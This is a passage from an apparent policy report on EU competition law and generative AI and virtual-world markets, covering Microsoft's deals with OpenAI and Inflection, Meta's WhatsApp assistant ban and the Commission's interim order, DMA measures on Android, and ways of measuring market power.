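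The staff also hoped that public supercomputers and easier switching would help new firms enter. The EU had eight supercomputers in service through its EuroHPC partnership and was building a ninth, Jupiter, in Germany. By late 2025 it had announced 19 "AI Factories" in 16 countries, with up to 25,000 advanced processors each. These could help a start-up train or fine-tune a model, but their scale is modest next to private spending. The €20 billion planned for all five Gigafactories compares with $400 billion of capital spending by the five largest American technology companies in 2025 alone, according to the OECD. The Data Act, a recent EU law, was meant to make it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. A new provider can more easily win customers who are able to switch or use several providers at once.

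Open and efficient models had the clearest effect of all these forces. In March 2024, Küsters and Kullas expected a "winner-takes-most" market for foundation models. In 2026, they wrote that the market had become much more competitive than they had expected, and gave open models much of the credit. On some benchmarks, the performance gap between open and closed models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year. DeepSeek reportedly spent $5.6 million on the training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, not counting earlier research or the purchase of the chips.

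The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, though some of the increase may reflect wider coverage in the commercial database it used. Over the same period, quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. A customer's total bill can still rise, because these prices are per token and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots do.

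A good, cheap model may still fail to win customers. Küsters and Kullas cite research on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Closed models accounted for 80% of use, although they cost about six times as much on average as open ones and often performed only slightly better. Customers may have stayed with them out of habit, or because they valued qualities that benchmarks don't measure. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the global market, so its customers may not be typical.

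Although chips and cloud services remained concentrated, many firms entered the market for models because most of them did not need to own these scarce inputs. They could rent computing power or build on someone else's open model. ITIF and ICC were right that firms could enter this way, but the newcomers' success does not show that they could survive if a supplier raised its prices, gave priority to its own models or stopped releasing open ones.

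### Virtual worlds

There was much less evidence on virtual worlds. Kowalski and colleagues gave no market shares, prices or user numbers, and most of the barriers they described were ones contributors expected to arise later. Some contributors wanted to treat operating systems and app stores as separate layers, in addition to the brief's three layers of technologies, platforms and services.

The main worry was that a company strong in one layer could control the others. Meta had headsets, an app store, virtual content and data from its social networks. Apple's headset ran on its own chip and operating system. On the industrial side, Nvidia sold both specialised chips and the Omniverse platform. A start-up with a better platform might still need one of these companies' headsets or chips. But as in AI, combining the layers could also lower costs and improve the product.

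Contributors expected stronger network effects in virtual worlds than in AI. Users attract the companies that sell services on a platform, and the services attract more users. A small platform has trouble starting this process, especially if companies must rebuild their services with each platform's own development tools. Users can also become locked in. Someone who has bought virtual clothes or furniture may lose them by leaving, and a manufacturer may lose the digital twin of its factory. The staff thought network effects might be stronger on consumer platforms but did not rule them out on industrial ones.

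Open standards could reduce this lock-in by letting people take their avatars, purchases and models to a competing platform. Supporters of closed systems replied that such systems could be more secure and better suited to particular users. The staff said only that finding the right balance was crucial.

Some contributors also warned of "kill zones", parts of the market that start-ups and their investors avoid because a large company is too strong or likely to enter. This harm is hard to detect because the companies that might have competed were never founded. Others pointed to growing concentration in video games, which could give the leading games companies an advantage in virtual worlds.

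Contributors disagreed on whether any of this justified action. Some wanted a wider DMA, while others thought it too early to identify competition problems and considered existing law sufficient. Video Games Europe's *Call for Contributions* (2024) makes the latter case in detail. The association represents 19 games companies and 13 national trade bodies. It traced virtual worlds back to Mazewar, a networked game from 1974, and said the industry was already moving towards open standards. It supported voluntary work on these standards but opposed a legal duty to make platforms interoperable, because this might lock in one business model before anyone knew what users wanted.

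As evidence of competition, Video Games Europe said that the EU had more than 5,500 games companies in 2021, about 500 more than in 2019. It also pointed to the 2.4 million developers who had made games and other experiences on the platform Roblox. These figures show that it is easy to create something for a virtual world, but they are weak evidence of how easy it is to launch a rival to Roblox. The developers on Roblox depend on it for their access to users.

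The association argued more convincingly that virtual worlds had no clear definition and that their boundary with video games was fluid. Legislators would have had to define virtual world platforms before adding them to the DMA's list, and Kowalski and colleagues accepted that a clear definition was not yet possible.

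## Whether existing law can deal with partnerships and control of distribution

Kowalski and colleagues described five ways in which large firms could harm competition in generative AI. They looked for answers in existing EU competition law and did not ask for new powers.

### Five risks to competition

A company that controls a key input may refuse to supply its rivals or reserve the input for a favoured partner. For example, a large cloud company might give one model developer exclusive use of its AI chips and offer everyone else worse terms. A dominant firm could also restrict access to data by buying exclusive rights to the best source in a specialised field, or to talent by hiring away a competitor's key engineers.

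Another risk is leveraging, in which a firm uses its power in one market to gain an advantage in another. A company that runs a marketplace for AI models could display its own model above competing ones, which is called self-preferencing. A firm could also tie two products, for example by requiring anyone who wants its search engine to use its AI model too. The Commission had precedents for both practices: Google Shopping for self-preferencing and Google Android for tying.

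Competitors may also agree to compete less, or exchange commercially sensitive information. For example, a cloud company and a start-up that both sell chatbots could learn each other's prices or product plans through a partnership. In their conclusions, the staff also raised concerns about employers agreeing not to hire each other's key employees.

In a margin squeeze, a vertically integrated company that supplies its own competitors raises the price of the input, or cuts the price of its own final product, until competitors cannot make a profit even if they are equally efficient. Suppose a cloud company charges a start-up €9 a month for the computing power to serve one chatbot customer, and sells its own chatbot for €10 a month. If each has €2 of other monthly costs per customer, the start-up loses €1 a month on each customer when it matches the price. The cloud company makes a profit as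 long as the computing power costs it less than €8 to provide.

Finally, a large firm may buy a young company to remove a future rival. In a killer acquisition, the buyer shuts down the product that would have competed with its own. In a reverse killer acquisition, the buyer keeps the product it bought and drops its plans to develop one itself. Either way, customers have one product when they might have had two.

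### Measuring market power

Refusal to supply, leveraging and margin squeeze are usually unlawful only if the firm is dominant, so a developer with a tenth of the market can usually favour its own products. The staff suggested some starting points for defining the market. One was to separate the inputs that developers buy from the models they sell. Investigators might then distinguish models for consumers from models for businesses, or models that run in the cloud from those that run on a device.

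Revenue could be a misleading measure of market share. A free chatbot with 50 million users may bring in almost nothing, and an open model may earn its developer nothing even if thousands of companies depend on it. Besides users, tokens and downloads, the staff suggested counting requests from other companies' software and, for an open model, the models others had derived from it. The computing power used to generate a model's answers could serve as a rough sign of quality.

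Measures such as downloads, tokens and computing power can give very different results. A company may download a model and never use it, or serve a million customers from a single copy. An agent working through a long task may use more tokens than hundreds of people asking short questions, and heavy use of computing power may indicate an inefficient model rather than a good one. An investigator would have to compare several measures, and a company under investigation would likely prefer the one that made it look smallest.

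Even accurate market shares could understate the power of a firm with many connected products. Kowalski and colleagues pointed to the Commission's 2023 decision to block Booking's purchase of the online travel company eTraveli, in which it considered customers' inertia and tendency to accept defaults.

### Partnerships and minority investments

Besides supplying computing power, the large company in a partnership may build the start-up's model into an established product, which gives the start-up customers it could not easily have found alone. Kowalski and colleagues accepted that such deals could combine complementary skills, spread expertise and ease shortages. They thought non-exclusive partnerships could be good for competition, but that some partnerships could concentrate inputs among a few companies and leave start-ups dependent.

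Exclusive terms between a cloud company and an AI start-up can affect competitors and customers in several ways. If the start-up must buy all its computing power from the cloud company, other cloud companies lose a customer. If the cloud company reserves its chips for the start-up, other developers lose a supplier. If the start-up may sell its model only through that cloud, customers have to go there to get it. A contract can contain any of these terms even if the cloud company owns no shares in the start-up, so the size of an investment is a poor guide to how much harm the partnership might do.

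Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the main test of whether merger control could apply. In November 2023, OpenAI dismissed its chief executive and rehired him within days, and Microsoft obtained an observer's seat on the board. Vestager announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had been found not to have lasting control of OpenAI. Kowalski and colleagues made clear that this finding was preliminary and took the events of November into account.

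They did not explain their reasoning, but the conclusion is consistent with the test of lasting, decisive influence. An observer can normally attend board meetings but not vote. Microsoft probably had a strong bargaining position during the crisis because OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computing power, but this is different from a continuing right to appoint managers or veto a budget.

A start-up can therefore depend heavily on one investor without triggering merger control. Articles 101 and 102 still cover the terms of the partnership, and DG Competition kept this one under scrutiny. But the Commission has to find and prove an antitrust infringement, usually after the contract has taken effect, whereas it reviews mergers before they are completed.

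### Microsoft and Inflection

In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, but did not buy the company. The Commission nevertheless considered the deal a concentration, the EU Merger Regulation's term for a merger or a lasting change of control. It concluded from information the two companies provided that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the markets for foundation models and chatbots. Inflection had also announced that it would move to a different business, its AI studio. Inflection could still license its technology to others but had few people left to develop it.

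Under this reasoning, a company cannot escape merger control just by hiring a competitor's staff instead of buying its shares. The reasoning applies only when the hiring company gets nearly everything behind the competitor's market position, so a large company that hired a tenth of a start-up's engineers would probably fall outside it.

However, the deal did not meet the turnover thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows national authorities to refer some smaller deals. On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, by the gene-sequencing company Illumina. It held that a member state cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review under its own merger law. The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff,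 EU says* (2024) reports that the judges also said the Commission could not encourage such referrals.

The Dutch competition authority, ACM, said it then withdrew its request because the deal was below the Dutch thresholds and ACM did not yet have the power to examine such deals. All seven member states withdrew their requests. The Commission announced this on 18 September, a day before its deadline for deciding on the requests, in a statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced. The Commission never decided whether the deal harmed competition.

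National authorities that can review small deals may still refer them to the Commission, so its reach now depends partly on which member states have given their authorities that power. Article 102 could also apply if a dominant firm hired a competitor's staff to shut that competitor out of the market. But the Commission would have to prove dominance, which is hard to measure in a young market.

The OpenAI and Inflection deals fell outside EU merger control for different reasons, and one reform would not have covered both. Lower turnover thresholds could have brought in the Inflection deal, but not the OpenAI deal, which was excluded because it did not involve a acquisition of control. The eight civil society groups' proposal on minority investments could have covered OpenAI, but it would not have helped with Inflection.

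The Commission has since revised its merger guidelines. According to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026), the new guidelines explain for the first time how it will assess possible killer acquisitions. They also create an "Innovation Shield" for unproblematic deals involving research projects and innovative start-ups. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) reports that the Commission announced them on 7 December 2026 and that they apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027.

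The legal publisher Mondaq noted that the April 2026 draft guidelines also covered non-controlling minority shareholdings and AI ecosystems, while the law firm Reed Smith said that the draft left the legal test unchanged. Guidelines can make a review more thorough, but they cannot change which deals the Commission can review, because the regulation itself sets the thresholds and defines control. Another deal like Inflection's would still fall below those thresholds.

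### Reaching users

In 2024, DG Competition was looking into agreements under which phone makers such as Samsung pre-installed Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone. It was concerned that these agreements might make it harder for people to use other models, or for other developers to get theirs pre-installed. A phone has limited memory for a second model, and few people replace a default that works. The agreements' effect would depend largely on whether they were exclusive and how many phones they covered.

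The Commission can also deal with such problems under the DMA, without proving dominance, when a gatekeeper controls access through a designated service. Android and WhatsApp are both designated, but the Commission used the DMA for only one of them.

Companies used to offer their AI assistants on WhatsApp through the interface that businesses use to message customers. On 15 October 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning all general-purpose assistants except its own, Meta AI, and the ban took full effect in January 2026. In March, Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee. On 9 June 2026, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

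According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023 and to have abused this position by refusing access to infrastructure that it had developed for third parties and previously opened to them. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Vestager's successor, Teresa Ribera, said the fee Meta charged competitors for access to users was too high for them to sustain, so the Commission treated it as a continuing ban. The fee also resembles a margin squeeze, because Meta was charging competitors while offering the same users its own assistant.

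The order is an interim measure, which the Commission can impose before proving an infringement if a breach seems likely at first sight and waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm. It had last done so in 2019. The order will last until the final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Meta may still win the case. Ribera's reason for acting early was that the market might tip before an ordinary investigation ended, which was also the reason the Commission had given for the consultation.

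Existing law worked here because Meta's power was in an older market, messaging. The Commission could assess WhatsApp's position there without measuring Meta AI's share of the market for assistants. The remedy was also simple, since Meta only had to return to its earlier terms. If a platform had never admitted competitors, the Commission would have had to decide what access to require and at what price. Even with these advantages, the order came nearly eight months after Meta introduced the policy.

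Since March 2024, the DMA has required Google to let other companies' services work with Android's features as effectively as its own do. On 16 July 2026 the Commission specified what this means for AI. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that people will be able to call up a rival assistant by voice, as they now can with "Hey Google", and have it book a taxi in another app. A second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including chatbots that offer search.

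The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* covers 11 Android features, and the news site BTW Media lists on-device models among them. The decision therefore overlaps with the concern about Gemini Nano, but it does not remove the advantage of pre-installation, because a competitor that can use the same features still has to persuade people to install its assistant.

The Commission adopted these measures less than six months after opening the proceedings, and it did not have to prove dominance or harm. But Android users will not begin to see the changes until July 2027, more than three years after Google's duty took effect. The measures carry no fines because they specify how to comply and do not establish a breach. The fines in the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) concerned search rankings and Google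 Play. According to a legal commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, the final Android decision left Google more control than the April draft had.

### The rest of the supply chain

In March 2026, Ribera told a conference in Berlin, "We are looking at the entire AI stack", according to PYMNTS. She meant applications, models, training data, cloud infrastructure and energy. *AI stack sees EU plot intervention at almost all levels* (Hirst and Crofts, 2026) likewise described investigations at most levels of the stack, with some notable gaps.

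The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament, the Council* (2026), its first review of the DMA, mentions several of these investigations. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure under the DMA, as the eight civil society groups had suggested. It also opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing, and an antitrust case about Google's use of online content for AI.

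| Commission action | Closest risk in the brief | Law | Latest step described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Exclusive access to inputs | Merger control, then antitrust | Preliminary finding of no lasting control; scrutiny continued |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Removal of a rival | Merger control | No decision after referrals withdrawn, September 2024 |
| Amazon and Microsoft cloud services | Access to inputs | DMA | Investigations opened, November 2025 |
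| Google's use of online content | Access to inputs | Antitrust | Investigation opened |
| Meta and WhatsApp | Leveraging | Article 102 | Interim order, June 2026 |
| Google's Android and search data | Leveraging and access to inputs | DMA | Binding measures, July 2026 |

The Commission decided not to amend the DMA. It said it would use the law's existing flexibility for AI and could rely on competition law for new practices, citing the WhatsApp case as an example. The Commission's *DMA Review* lists the main AI themes from its consultation as interoperability, self-preferencing, access to data, dependence on cloud companies and cooperation between regulators. The first four largely match the brief's concerns about inputs and leveraging.

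This approach works best against companies that are already gatekeepers. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, pointed out that a standalone AI service can remain outside the DMA however important it becomes. The Commission plans to assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants. If they do, a chatbot could come under the DMA without new legislation, as long as its provider also met the gatekeeper tests.

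On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and independent audits (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, far above the Digital Markets Act's threshold for end users. But that is only one of the Act's gatekeeper tests, and the Commission would need a separate decision to make OpenAI a gatekeeper.
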